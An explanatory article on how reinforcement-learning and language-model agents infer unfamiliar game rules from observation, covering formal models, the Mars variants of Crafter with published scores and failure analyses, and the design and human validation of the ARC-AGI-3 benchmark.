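# How reinforcement-learning and language-model agents infer new rules from observation, and how this is tested

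## What it means to infer a rule and act on it

In the study of artificial agents, rule inference is the task of working out how an unfamiliar environment behaves from the results of one's own actions, and then acting on those conclusions. Researchers in reinforcement learning, who train programs by trial, error and reward, study this task, and more recently so do researchers who use language models as agents. Both groups work largely with games, because a game's designer can alter a rule and know exactly what changed.

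*Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an altered version of a survival game in which a player explores a grid, digs up materials and builds tools. Experienced players expect mining stone to yield stone and placing a table to use up wood. In the altered version, mining stone yields a diamond and placing a table uses up two diamonds. A newcomer mines a stone and gets a diamond. That might be a fluke, so the newcomer tries another stone, further off and later in the day, and gets a second diamond. The newcomer then places a table, and both diamonds disappear from the inventory.

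Later the player wants to make a wooden pickaxe, which requires a nearby table, but the only table is on the far side of the map. A player who has inferred that mining stone yields a diamond and that building a table takes two diamonds can mine any two stones within reach and build a new table there. A record of what happened on the particular squares seen earlier would not help with this.

### Environments, policies and rules

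In reinforcement learning, the environment is whatever responds to the agent's actions, which here is the game. Its state is the complete situation at one moment. In the game, this consists of what lies on each square, where the creatures stand, and what the player carries. An observation is the part of the state that the agent receives. In the game that Tang and colleagues altered, the world measures 64 by 64 squares, but the agent sees only a 7 by 9 window and a strip showing its inventory and health, so two different states can look the same. At each step the agent picks one of 17 actions. The reward is a number that scores the result. The agent receives plus 1 for each newly unlocked achievement, such as placing a table, plus 0.1 for each point of health gained, and minus 0.1 for each point lost.

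A policy is the mapping from what an agent observes to the action it takes. An episode is one attempt at the task, from start to end or reset. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard formal model of a task, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. The usual aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return, which is the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards counting for less.

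Rules live in the transition function. Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, study games without chance, where the next state follows exactly from the present one:

$$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, and $T$ the transition function. Read as a table, $T$ has one entry for every pairing of a state with an action, far more than any agent could try. It becomes learnable because a handful of rules generate the whole table. A rule, or mechanic, $m$ pairs a condition $c_m$ with a change $e_m$, and it fires whenever the condition holds. The next state is the present one with the change of every firing rule applied to it:

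$$s_{t+1} = s_t \oplus \{\, e_m(s_t, a_t) \;:\; c_m(s_t, a_t) = 1 \,\}$$

The braces collect the changes from all rules whose condition holds (has a value of 1), and $\oplus$ applies these changes to the state in the order the game's program specifies. For the stone rule, the condition is that the player faces a stone and chooses to mine it. The change is that the stone disappears and the diamond count rises by one. The condition does not depend on coordinates or the time of day, so the rule also applies to squares the player has never visited.

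This also gives a criterion for distinguishing a learned rule from memorised transitions. Onoda and colleagues count a rule as fully learned only when a model also predicts its effect in a position, on an object or in a level that it has not observed. The formula describes rules as the program implements them, but an agent may divide the program's behaviour into different rules. For example, "two stones buy a table" predicts well even though the program contains no such rule.

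### Why observations never fix one rule

Suppose the player has mined five stones and received five diamonds. The rule "stone yields diamonds" fits these observations, but so do "stone yields diamonds in this valley" and "stone yields diamonds until the player owns ten". There is no limit to the number of rules that fit the same observations but differ in what they predict for some future case.

The question of what justifies preferring the plain rule is a case of the problem of induction, which David Hume raised in 1739. Henderson reconstructs his argument in *The Problem of Induction*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In Hume's example, people expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because bread always has. This inference assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Henderson calls the Uniformity Principle. Hume argued that pure reasoning cannot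 establish the principle, since "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change". Experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from past experience to future cases already relies on it. Hume concluded that people make the inference out of custom, a habit of expecting things that have gone together before to do so again. Philosophers have since contested nearly every step of this argument. Some answer, for instance, that it would be enough to show that the conclusion is probable.

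A builder of agents can leave the sceptical question open, but the agent still needs some basis other than its observations for choosing among the rules that fit them. In a game, the designer can also make the course of nature change, as Hume thought possible, by programming the game's rules to change at, say, step 500.

Prior knowledge, meaning what the agent brings from training, does the choosing. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, express this with Bayes' rule. Write $\Omega$ for a candidate world model (a representation of how the environment responds to actions) and $e$ for the evidence:

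$$P(\Omega \mid e) \propto P(e \mid \Omega)\, P(\Omega)$$

A model's probability after the evidence is proportional to its earlier probability times the probability it gave that evidence. Suppose an agent favours "stone yields diamonds everywhere" over "only in this valley" by nine to one. Both models predicted the five diamonds with certainty, so the odds remain nine to one, and fifty more stones from the same valley would not change them. One stone from outside the valley would rule out one of the models. Ying and colleagues draw on research in which young children seem to seek out observations that distinguish between models, and they expect that any agent that learns from few interactions will need to do the same.

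They also build the prior in layers. Broad knowledge, such as an intuitive grasp of physics, narrows the range of plausible models for a new world before the first observation. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) shows how much such knowledge helps people. Volunteers played a game with a key, a door and spikes, and could guess what to do from a glance at the screen. When the researchers redrew the objects and ladders as blocks of plain colour without changing the rules, players took 4.3 minutes, more than twice as long as before, and died 11.1 times on average. In another version, the researchers swapped the appearances so that players' prior knowledge misled them.

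Language models' extensive prior knowledge can mislead them in this way. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the two models, from spring 2026, repeatedly interpreted unfamiliar mechanics as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or another familiar game. But by September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* described a newer model that formed useful working models of unfamiliar mechanics and chose for itself which notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans to carry forward.

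Removing prior knowledge would not solve the problem. Kirk and colleagues point out that it is easy to design families of environments in which nobody could generalise without strong knowledge of the new cases, and that a change that helps in some settings may well do harm in others.

### Four kinds of novelty

Researchers call an environment "new" in at least four situations, and an agent that copes with one of them may be helpless in another.

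The mildest change is a new layout under old rules. The stones are in different places but yield the same things as in training, so the agent has no new rule to infer. Much published work on generalisation tests little more than this. Kirk and colleagues surveyed 55 test environments in 2021 and found that 42 varied the starting state, while 19 varied the dynamics and only one varied the dynamics alone. Ying and colleagues set a stricter standard, calling a game novel only if its rules, object properties or objectives are unknown, hidden or changing. An unseen instance of a familiar structure does not qualify.

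An agent may instead face new rules from the start of the test. For example, stone gave stone throughout training but gives diamonds throughout the test. What the agent learned in training now misleads it, but every observation it makes during the test is evidence about the same set of rules.

Under rule drift, the stone rule changes without notice while the agent is playing. Diamonds the agent collected before the change are evidence about the old rule, not the current one. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) describes this as a problem of validity, because the agent has to infer both the current rule and which parts of its record still support it. Old evidence may become useful again if an earlier set of rules returns.

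Some mid-task changes don't seriously test this. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), which studies agents that work at a computer's command line, classifies a renamed directory as weak novelty, because the agent can find the new location with one obvious look and keep its strategy. A tool whose behaviour changes without warning during the task counts as strong novelty, because the agent has to revise its plan after seeing evidence that something is wrong.

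Last, the agent may not know the goal, which is a separate problem from not knowing the rules. By step 4 of one game that ARC Prize analysed, Opus 4.7 had identified which action rotated a container, and by step 6 it had seen which action dipped the container in paint. It never inferred that the goal was to use these actions to reproduce the target picture in the corner, and it scored 0%.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced those games, divides the agent's task into exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. The agent receives no instructions and no statement of the objective. In the stone game, exploration means hitting the stone, and modelling means inferring the rule from the diamonds that turn up. Goal-setting would mean realising that tables are worth having, if the agent had not been given a list of achievements. Planning and execution mean working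 out a route to the nearest two stones and walking it. Opus 4.7 had explored and had modelled at least part of its game, but it failed at goal-setting. It would also have scored zero if it had never found the rotating action, so the score alone does not show which step failed.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies changes by what changes and when. The change can be in the distribution of starting states, the way states produce observations, the way the policy runs (on less precise hardware, for example), the transition dynamics, or the reward. It can happen between training and test, during interaction, or both. Under this taxonomy, a new layout is a change in starting states. New rules and rule drift are both changes in dynamics, but they happen at different times. A new goal is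 a change in reward, though a goal can also be unknown without having changed.

On this account, drift is a change in the environment's dynamics, not movement under a constant rule. Obstacles that advance one square per step make each frame look different, but the dynamics shift only if the obstacles start to advance by two. An agent may not be able to tell the difference from what it has observed. If stone has always yielded diamonds by day and coal by night, the first night will look exactly like drift to an agent that has only seen daylight.

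An agent may not be able to detect a change just by watching. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left of a room with probability 0.7 and sees its true side through a camera. After the change, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera image is mirrored. The camera still shows it starting on the left 70% of the time, so the agent can tell that something is different only when it moves and its view moves the wrong way.

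### What differs between training and test

Kirk and colleagues make the comparison exact with a contextual Markov decision process, which adds a context $c$ to an ordinary one. The context may be a random seed, a label or a list of settings, and it determines everything about the environment except which actions exist. In the stone game, $c$ could consist of a map seed, what stone yields and what a table requires. Each episode has one context, drawn at the start and fixed until the end. Training contexts come from a set $C_{train}$ and test contexts from a set $C_{test}$, and the aim is a high expected return on $C_{test}$.

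Each kind of novelty can now be defined by how the test contexts differ from the training contexts. When only the layout is new, the test contexts have new map seeds, but every other setting is familiar from training. When the rules are new, the test contexts have rule settings that no training context had. In a middle case, which Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation, the test combines settings that appeared only separately in training. For example, stone yields diamonds in some training worlds and tables cost diamonds in others, but both rules hold together only in the test worlds.

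Rule inference also requires that the context $c$ be hidden, so that the agent can learn about it only from the consequences of actions. If the agent is given the game's settings, it can follow them as instructions without inferring anything.

Rule drift does not fit this framework, because the definition gives probability zero to any transition in which $c$ changes within an episode. Describing drift requires dropping that condition. The framework also does not formally distinguish a layout from a rule. The context is part of the state, so a world with new rules is an unvisited region of one very large environment with a single transition function. The designer has to specify which entries of $c$ change where objects are and which change what actions do.

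Researchers often report the generalisation gap, which is the expected return on training contexts minus the expected return on test contexts. The gap is not enough on its own to measure generalisation, because a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of about zero.

### Robust policies and agents that learn

A policy can succeed under new rules without inferring them. For example, whenever an agent needs a table, it could dig up everything nearby and keep trying to build until a table appears. This would work in many altered versions of the game, but the agent would be no faster at building its hundredth table than its first. Such a policy is robust, but an agent that learns would act differently the second time because of what happened the first time.

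A memoryless policy is written $\pi(a \mid o)$, where the action $a$ depends only on the current observation $o$. A learning agent needs something like $\pi(a \mid o, C)$, where $C$ is a record of the interaction so far. A test can distinguish the two by presenting the same observation after two different histories, one in which stone gave diamonds and one in which it gave coal, and checking whether the choice of action changes accordingly. Run and Ding insist that the evidence in the record must change later decisions in a way that serves the task, not just that the model takes a record as input.

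Standard training tends to produce the memoryless kind. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows why with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a garment and must name it. A wrong guess loses one point and the same picture stays; a right guess ends the episode. An agent trained with DQN, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, could learn the answer to every training picture, so it never needed a second guess. On new pictures it was sometimes wrong, and then it repeated the same wrong guess at every step. Two variants did equally well in training but better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other worked down its list of candidates by elimination.

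Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to the agent's uncertainty about its environment. Its training is compatible with many possible worlds, and at test time it cannot see which one it is in. Even an environment that displays its full state is therefore partly hidden from the agent, and the best policy in a partly hidden environment generally has to use the agent's history. DQN optimised for the training contexts, in which nothing was hidden from it.

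Their other example is an imagined robot zookeeper that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can read a map, which it has learned to do perfectly for every training zoo, or peek through the windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. Training favours the map, but if the robot misreads more than 5% of new maps, peeking is the better policy.

In-context learning stores what an agent learns in its input or internal state and leaves the network's weights fixed. Test-time training stores it in the weights by updating them on observations from the new environment, as Onoda and colleagues do after every transition. In-context learning is compatible with zero-shot evaluation, though that term can mislead. Kirk and colleagues allow no further training on the test environments, but a policy that reads its own history may still adapt within the episode.

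Three kinds of agent recur in these experiments. The first is trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which adjusts a network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The second, DreamerV3, also learns a world model and improves its policy on experience it simulates with that model. Tang and colleagues trained both from scratch for a million steps in each altered world, and note that this is not quick adaptation to a new environment. The third is a language model in a harness, the software that supplies the model with observations, memory and tools and carries out the actions it chooses. Tang and colleagues' harness gave the model the game screen as text, with the coordinates of objects and the contents of the inventory. The model's weights did not change during play, so it could use what it had learned about stone and diamonds only if that information appeared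 again in its text input.

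## Changing the rules of a familiar game

One way to give an agent unfamiliar rules is to alter a game it already knows. Tang and colleagues did this in 2024 with Mars, the test in which mining stone yields a diamond. They published the rules of every altered world, the results of every agent and several follow-up experiments, so readers can see how Mars was built and why the agents failed. The original scores are for GPT-4 and other agents of 2024, so they don't show what agents can do now.

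Mars modifies Crafter, a survival game that Danijar Hafner introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021). Crafter defines 22 achievements, many of which build on one another. The player fells trees by hand, turns two wood into a table and makes a wooden pickaxe beside it. The player needs the wooden pickaxe to mine stone and coal, a stone pickaxe to mine iron, and an iron pickaxe, which also requires a furnace, to mine diamond. The player also has to eat, drink, sleep, and survive zombies and skeletons. GPT-4 correctly answered 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions about Crafter, so an altered version conflicts with the model's existing knowledge. The normal game serves as a comparison.

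### Three kinds of change

Terrain changes affect where materials lie and what happens to a player who walks on them. For example, coal may appear near grass, or lava may be safe to cross. Survival changes affect creatures, food and drink, so a cow may shoot arrows and a zombie may be good to eat. Task-dependency changes affect what each material yields, which tool is required to collect it, and what materials are needed to make tables and furnaces.

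Tang and colleagues consider task dependencies the hardest of the three, as the world that changes only these illustrates. There, the player can collect wood from grass, diamonds from stone and coal from diamond blocks with bare hands. The player uses two diamonds to make a table, and one wood to make a wooden pickaxe at the table. With that pickaxe, the player can mine iron from coal blocks and then make an iron pickaxe. Trees are the only source of stone, and collecting it from them requires an iron pickaxe. The player therefore has to make the iron pickaxe before the stone one, which reverses the normal order. An agent that plays by habit gets nothing when it hits a tree without the iron pickaxe.

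By contrast, the world that changes only terrain contains no new rule about actions. Iron now appears next to sand and trees next to paths, but mining and building work as before.

### Keeping an altered world playable

Reassigning rules at random often produces a game that nobody can finish. To avoid this, Tang and colleagues change only what existing objects do, and they require every item to have at least one source and every tool to have a use. Under a principle they call resource balance, if one event increases a resource, another must decrease it, and vice versa. For instance, if cows now damage the player's health, something else must restore it, such as eating a zombie.

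The game must also supply enough materials for all the achievements. If they consume five diamonds and the player can obtain only four, the player cannot complete them. The program checks this by simulating unlocking every achievement and confirming that the materials do not run out. Counting the blocks on the starting map is not enough, because mining a tree may leave behind coal or another tree.

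The remaining danger is a deadlock, in which getting an item requires already having it. Suppose the program has drawn these rules:

- A tree yields wood, but only to a player with a wooden pickaxe.
- Nothing else yields wood.
- A wooden pickaxe costs one wood, and the player must stand near a table.

The program builds an and-or tree to check whether the player can obtain the wooden pickaxe. The pickaxe is an "and" node because the player needs both the wood and the table. Wood is an "or" node because any one source would do. A depth-first search then follows one chain of requirements to its end before trying another. In this world, the pickaxe requires wood, wood requires the tree that supplies it, and that tree requires the pickaxe. The player would need a pickaxe to get the first one, and wood has no other source, so the world fails the check.

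If the agent can also collect wood from grass by hand, the "or" node gains a second branch with no requirements, so wood is obtainable. The search then returns to the table, which requires two diamonds. The agent can collect diamonds from stone by hand, so both of the pickaxe's requirements are met and it passes.

The map can cause a deadlock even when the recipes contain no loop. For example, a player who must mine stone before diamonds and cannot walk over diamonds can get neither if diamonds surround every stone. A separate program checks for this by combining the recipes with the terrain and the list of materials a player can walk on.

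As a last check, Tang and colleagues invited skilled Crafter players to try the seven worlds they had chosen. After five episodes of practice, these players earned rewards of 16 to 18, with 22 achievements available. The worlds are therefore playable, at least by people who know the original game well. However, these checks do not make the worlds equally difficult.

### How the Crafter score works

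The reward, at one point per achievement plus small adjustments for health, treats an easy achievement and a hard one alike. Crafter's score does not. For each achievement, the success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent unlocks it at least once. The score averages these rates on a logarithmic scale:

$$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln(1+s_i)\right)-1$$

Here $N$ is the number of achievements, normally 22, and $s_i$ is the success rate on achievement $i$ in percent, from 0 to 100. Adding 1 keeps the logarithm defined when a success rate is zero.

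In a game with only two achievements, an agent that always unlocks the first and never the second has success rates of 100% and 0%, so it scores $\sqrt{101 \times 1} - 1$, or about 9. An agent that unlocks each in half of its episodes scores $\sqrt{51 \times 51} - 1 = 50$. Both average one achievement per episode and earn the same reward for achievements, but the second agent scores more than five times as high.

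The formula favours breadth. Raising the success rate on one achievement from 0% to 1% adds slightly more to the score than raising another from 50% to 100%. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* defends this by arguing that it accounts for difficulty without anyone having to rate the achievements beforehand. An agent that masters the easy achievements and ignores the rest can collect a good reward, but its score rises slowly.

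This makes the percentages easy to misread. One GPT-4 agent earned a reward of 9.0 in the normal game, which means about nine of the 22 achievements, but scored 13%. The score is also sensitive to luck when there are few trials. With nine trials, one unlikely success raises an achievement's success rate from 0% to 11%, which alone would lift an overall score of 7% to about 8%.

### The agents and their scores

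Tang and colleagues tested each agent in the normal game and in seven altered worlds, which covered each of the three kinds of change alone, each pair, and all three together. PPO and DreamerV3 trained separately in each world and then played 20 test trials there. The GPT-4 agents played nine trials per world, in four harnesses.

ReAct has the model alternate between written reasoning and actions. Reflexion adds a step in which the model reviews its recent history and results. Both kept at most 10 steps or 3,896 tokens (the units of text a language model processes) of recent play, so anything they learned earlier could drop out. Skill Library breaks tasks into subgoals and stores the plans that succeeded. Induction from Reflection, which Tang and colleagues proposed, extends Skill Library. After every subgoal, whether it succeeded or not, the model has to write down what the game's rules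 might be and store these statements in a rule library for later planning. Skill Library and Induction from Reflection each had five episodes to learn before the test.

The GPT-4 agents' prompts described the game as "counter-commonsense" and stated that some mechanics differed from Minecraft, which Crafter resembles. With these prompts, Mars tests whether an agent can find out what changed, but not whether it would notice a change without being told.

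The table below gives scores in percent. The second DreamerV3 column comes from a separate test in which the agent had trained only on the normal game.

| World | DreamerV3, trained in that world | DreamerV3, trained in normal game | ReAct | Reflexion | Skill Library | Induction from Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal game | 14.2 | 14.2 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 13.0 |
| Terrain | 13.0 | 6.8 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 11.9 | 11.8 |
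| Survival | 10.8 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 9.7 | 11.0 |
| Task dependency | 12.1 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 6.9 |
| Terrain and survival | 7.9 | 3.8 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Terrain and task | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| Survival and task | 15.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| All three | 4.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

PPO never got above 2% in any world, including the normal game, so its results say little about changed rules.

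The first DreamerV3 column shows that a learner with enough experience can make progress in these worlds. It does not measure quick adaptation, although it looks like the best adaptation in the table, because the agent is tested on the same rules it trained on. An agent that trains for a million steps in a world where stone yields diamonds has never seen stone yield anything else, so it has no old rule to give up.

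The second column is more relevant to the question. Tang and colleagues tested the DreamerV3 trained in normal Crafter in the altered worlds. Other researchers have run this kind of test with altered Atari games. DreamerV3's reward fell from 11.5 to 3.0 when the task dependencies changed, while the version trained in that world earned 8.8. Its reward also fell to 5.3 in the terrain world, where every action works as before, so some of its losses in the other worlds may come from unfamiliar scenery rather than unfamiliar rules.

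In Tang and colleagues' results table, some baselines scored higher in altered worlds than in the normal game, although the paper says that all of them did worse. Skill Library scored higher in the terrain and survival worlds, Reflexion scored higher in three altered worlds, and DreamerV3 got its highest score when survival and task rules were changed together. Several of these differences are small enough to be chance, but the published rules suggest that some alterations made the game easier. In the survival-and-task world, the player can mine stone and coal by hand, and a tree can yield a diamond, which is the last material a player reaches in normal Crafter. In the survival world, cows shoot arrows, but zombies do no harm by coming near and skeletons do not shoot.

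The number of altered categories is a poor measure of difficulty. DreamerV3 scored 15.9% when survival and task rules changed together, but 10.8% when only survival rules changed and 12.1% when only task dependencies changed. Each combination has only one world, so the effect of the category cannot be separated from the effect of the particular rules the program drew.

Induction from Reflection had the best score of the four GPT-4 harnesses in only four of the seven altered worlds. ReAct beat it in two, including the one with all three changes, and Skill Library narrowly beat it in the terrain world. ReAct is an imperfect comparison because it had no learning episodes or long-term memory. Skill Library is the better control, since Induction from Reflection is the same system with rule-writing added. Adding rule-writing raised the score in six of the seven altered worlds, most clearly under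 changed task dependencies, where it rose from 1.5% to 6.9%.

### Why the GPT-4 agents failed

Of the three single changes, changing the task dependencies hurt all four GPT-4 harnesses most. Skill Library's performance fell furthest, and its stored plans show how. In the task-dependency world, wood comes from grass. The planner wrote a plan to get wood by mining a tree, but the part of the system that carries out plans happened to mine grass, and wood appeared in the inventory. Skill Library then stored "mine a tree" as a successful way to get wood, rather than recording that the wood came from grass, and used the wrong plan again.

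Writing down rules should prevent this, but only if the rules are right. Tang and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the rule library with the true rules of each world. After five episodes, the library contained about 28% of the true rules, and at most 68% of the rules in it were correct. The second figure probably makes the agent look better than it is, because statements such as "the player can move left on the path" count as correct rules. The agent recovered terrain rules most easily and task dependencies least easily.

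The agent missed some rules because it never ran the experiments that would have revealed them. In one world, mining a diamond block by hand yields coal, but GPT-4 expected to need an iron pickaxe and did not try without one. The agent could also record a wrong rule after seeing evidence against it. It once mined a diamond block by accident and received coal, but it recorded the normal game's rule that interacting with a diamond block collects the diamond.

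The agent did not always act on a correct rule. In one log, the model wrote that a table requires two diamonds and that it should therefore get diamonds, but it then planned to mine grass for more wood and place the table.

To separate finding rules from using them, Tang and colleagues gave ReAct the full rules of the altered survival-and-task world. Its score rose from 1.3% to 9.2%. In the normal game, stating the rules raised its score from 8.0% to 11.6%. The gap between the two worlds thus shrank from 6.7 points to 2.4, which suggests that ReAct scored lower in the altered world mostly because it did not know the rules. The result for reward is less clear, since that gap shrank only by about half, from 6.2 to 3.0. This test of one harness in one world cannot show whether the remaining gaps come from trouble applying strange rules, as Tang and colleagues believe, or from the altered world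 being harder even for a player who knows its rules.

One rule may account for much of the improvement. In the survival-and-task world, the player can drink water or lava only with a sapling in the inventory. An agent that does not learn this risks dying of thirst before it can attempt most of the achievements. In one GPT-4 log, the agent had a drink level of 1 out of 9. It tried the water twice, saw no change, and wrote that further attempts might not help. It never connected the problem with a missing item. Because a single undiscovered rule can end an episode, a score near zero does not mean that the agent learned almost nothing.

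Another experiment gave ReAct the rules of normal Crafter instead. This made almost no difference in the normal game, presumably because GPT-4 had already learned them, but when the task dependencies were changed, it lowered reward from 5.0 to 1.8. Repeating the familiar rules in the prompt seems to have made it harder for the agent to act on what it observed.

### Later runs of Mars

In *WALL-E 2.0*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) kept GPT-4 and the five learning episodes but changed the harness. Their agent turns the rules it infers into short programs that predict whether a proposed action will succeed. If a program predicts failure, the model has to reconsider before acting. The agent's average score across the seven altered worlds is 15.2%, compared with 6.6% for Induction from Reflection.

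The new agent's average combines very uneven scores. It scored 50.8% in the survival world and 27.8% in the terrain world, but 9.3% under changed task dependencies and 2.2% with all three changes. With terrain and task rules changed together, it scored 4.7%, below the 7.1% of Induction from Reflection. It was also better at the normal game, where it scored 20.3%, so not all of its improvement is adaptation. Under changed task dependencies, it kept 46% of its normal score, while Induction from Reflection had kept 53% of its own. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their form of rule cannot capture the more complex mechanics. The rules are programs that predict whether an action will succeed, which helps little when mining stone succeeds as usual but yields something unexpected.

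Newer models have since played Mars. *OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on it, mostly with extended reasoning switched off. The OntoAct system extracts general conditions from records of earlier exploration and checks each proposed action against them. It had the highest average score over the seven altered worlds, about 50% above the next best method, though combined changes remained difficult. A competing method that also learned rules failed because its conditions were so restrictive that they blocked its plans, and the agent repeatedly waited instead of acting.

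In *RoleWorld*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate what an agent learns in the normal game, in the altered world before the test, and during the test, which the original design did not do. They also state which of these three stages each agent gets. Their own agent learns for at most five episodes in the normal game and then enters an altered world without practice. It keeps general rules, such as that mining a material yields an item, and revises which material yields which item as evidence comes in. This suits Mars particularly well, because Mars reassigns the functions of familiar objects and adds none. They limit their method to changes that the rules learned in the normal game can express, so success on Mars would not show that it can handle an entirely new kind of mechanic.

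Both 2026 runs reuse the seven worlds from 2024. The rules of those worlds have been public since then, so they may be in a recent model's training data. Testing on new worlds, which Mars can generate, would remove that doubt.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested the strongest models of autumn 2026, which neither run included, in 20 newly written text games with hidden rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Claude Opus 5.5 improved its normalised score by 23 points between its early and late episodes, so we can't infer from GPT-4's failures on Mars whether current models can learn rules that contradict common sense.

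Li and colleagues also compared ways of carrying experience from one episode to the next, which bears on the idea behind Induction from Reflection. With the model Kimi K3, complete records of past play worked better than any method that condensed them into lessons or plans. With Claude Opus 5, two of the condensing methods reached higher peak scores than the complete records. Condensing can leave an agent with nothing to check a mistaken rule against, because the rule has replaced the observation behind it, as happened to GPT-4 with the diamond block.

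## Inventing games without instructions and scoring what is learned

Mars works by contradicting what a model knows about one game, and its seven worlds have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them. A designer can avoid both limits by inventing games that no model has seen. An invented game has no normal version to compare it with, so the designer has to establish in other ways that the game is new, that someone can learn it, and what a score on it means.

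Ying and colleagues argued for such games in 2025. In their view, most tests of generalisation measure how much an agent's performance changes in a new environment, but not how efficiently the agent builds a model of it. They want the games to be intuitive for ordinary people and varied, so that one might depend on the physics of objects and another on the intentions of a second player. Because games become less novel as people and models gain experience with them, they propose that a benchmark should keep producing new ones. Designers could alter the rules or goals of existing games, or have language models propose new mechanics and let people try the results.

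When a test uses games that people find intuitive, an agent can do worse than people because it lacks their prior knowledge, even if it draws equally good conclusions from what it observes. A game feels intuitive when it fits what people already know, which is why redrawing familiar objects as plain blocks slowed players down.

### The design of ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 games, in March 2026. It follows much of the plan by Ying and co-authors, who include François Chollet, the creator of the ARC series of tests. In one game, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes, the player moves around a map and must put a symbol through several transformations before bringing it to another object. The player learns from the prompt only that this is a game and that the goal is to win, and has to discover the rest.

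On each turn, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, or a short sequence of grids if something moves. It then takes one action. The available actions vary by game and can include five keys, an undo action and a click on any of the 4,096 cells. Nothing changes while the agent is thinking, so reaction speed does not matter.

The games draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry, gravity, and the understanding that objects persist and collide and that some things pursue goals. The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of real objects, and conventions such as green meaning "go".

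Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial that shows, without words, how the player can affect the world. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones, and the designers avoided games that only scale up a single mechanic. A player who passes level 2 with a half-correct rule is therefore likely to have trouble at level 5.

### Checking that a game is new and learnable

To check that two games differ, the designers ask whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If so, the games are probably too similar. For example, if each game has a 200-line solution, a shared solution of 200 lines or fewer would suggest the games are too similar, but one of 300 lines would not.

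This test is lenient because it catches near-duplicates but would pass two games that share most of their mechanics. A program that solves both games also solves each of them, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest solution to either one. If the separate solutions are as short as possible, the shared one can reach the 50% mark only when all three have the same length, which means a solution to one game already solves the other.

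The designers use random play to check that levels can't be won by luck. They first run up to 50,000 random steps to find levels that can be won by accident. A second run extends to 1,000,000 steps, and no level after the tutorial may be won during it. The designers also map each level as a graph of game states connected by actions, which lets them calculate or bound the probability that random play wins. Their limit is 1 in 10,000. If an attempt lasts 100 steps, a million steps contain 10,000 attempts, and random play would have a 63% chance of winning a level exactly at that limit at least once, so the two checks are about equally strict. Tutorials can be much easier. For example, random play wins the first level of the symbol game once in 355 tries.

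These checks were introduced because brute force worked on some of the three games that the foundation released as a preview in July 2025. The winning entry in the preview competition trained a small network to predict which actions would change the picture, then favoured those actions. It completed 18 levels in 255,964 actions. This kind of search does better than random play, so it can still work on a game that passes the random-play checks. The main defence against it is the scoring, which penalises wasted actions.

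About ten members of the public tried each game in a San Francisco test centre. They had never seen the game, had one attempt, and received about $130 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they solved. A game qualified if at least two people finished every level.

This is the basis for the claim "Humans score 100%" in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the number of plays and solves for each of the 25 public games. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. In total, 145 of 342 plays (42%) ended with the whole game solved, and the public games are easier than the others.

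### Training data and hidden games

The two earlier ARC tests, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), consist of static puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Official scores came from private puzzles, so no model could have memorised the answers.

When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model received each grid as an array of integers. The prompt did not mention ARC or include a key matching integers to colours. Yet in its reasoning, the model referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, as ARC does. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training.

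The evidence shows that the model was familiar with the format, but not that it had seen the private puzzles. A model could also learn the colour code from public discussions of ARC. But familiarity may be enough to spoil the test. A developer can have a model invent millions of ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. If the private puzzles resemble the public ones, this training will cover most of what they require, leaving the model little to infer. The designers believe this happened with both tests, whether or not any developer intended it.

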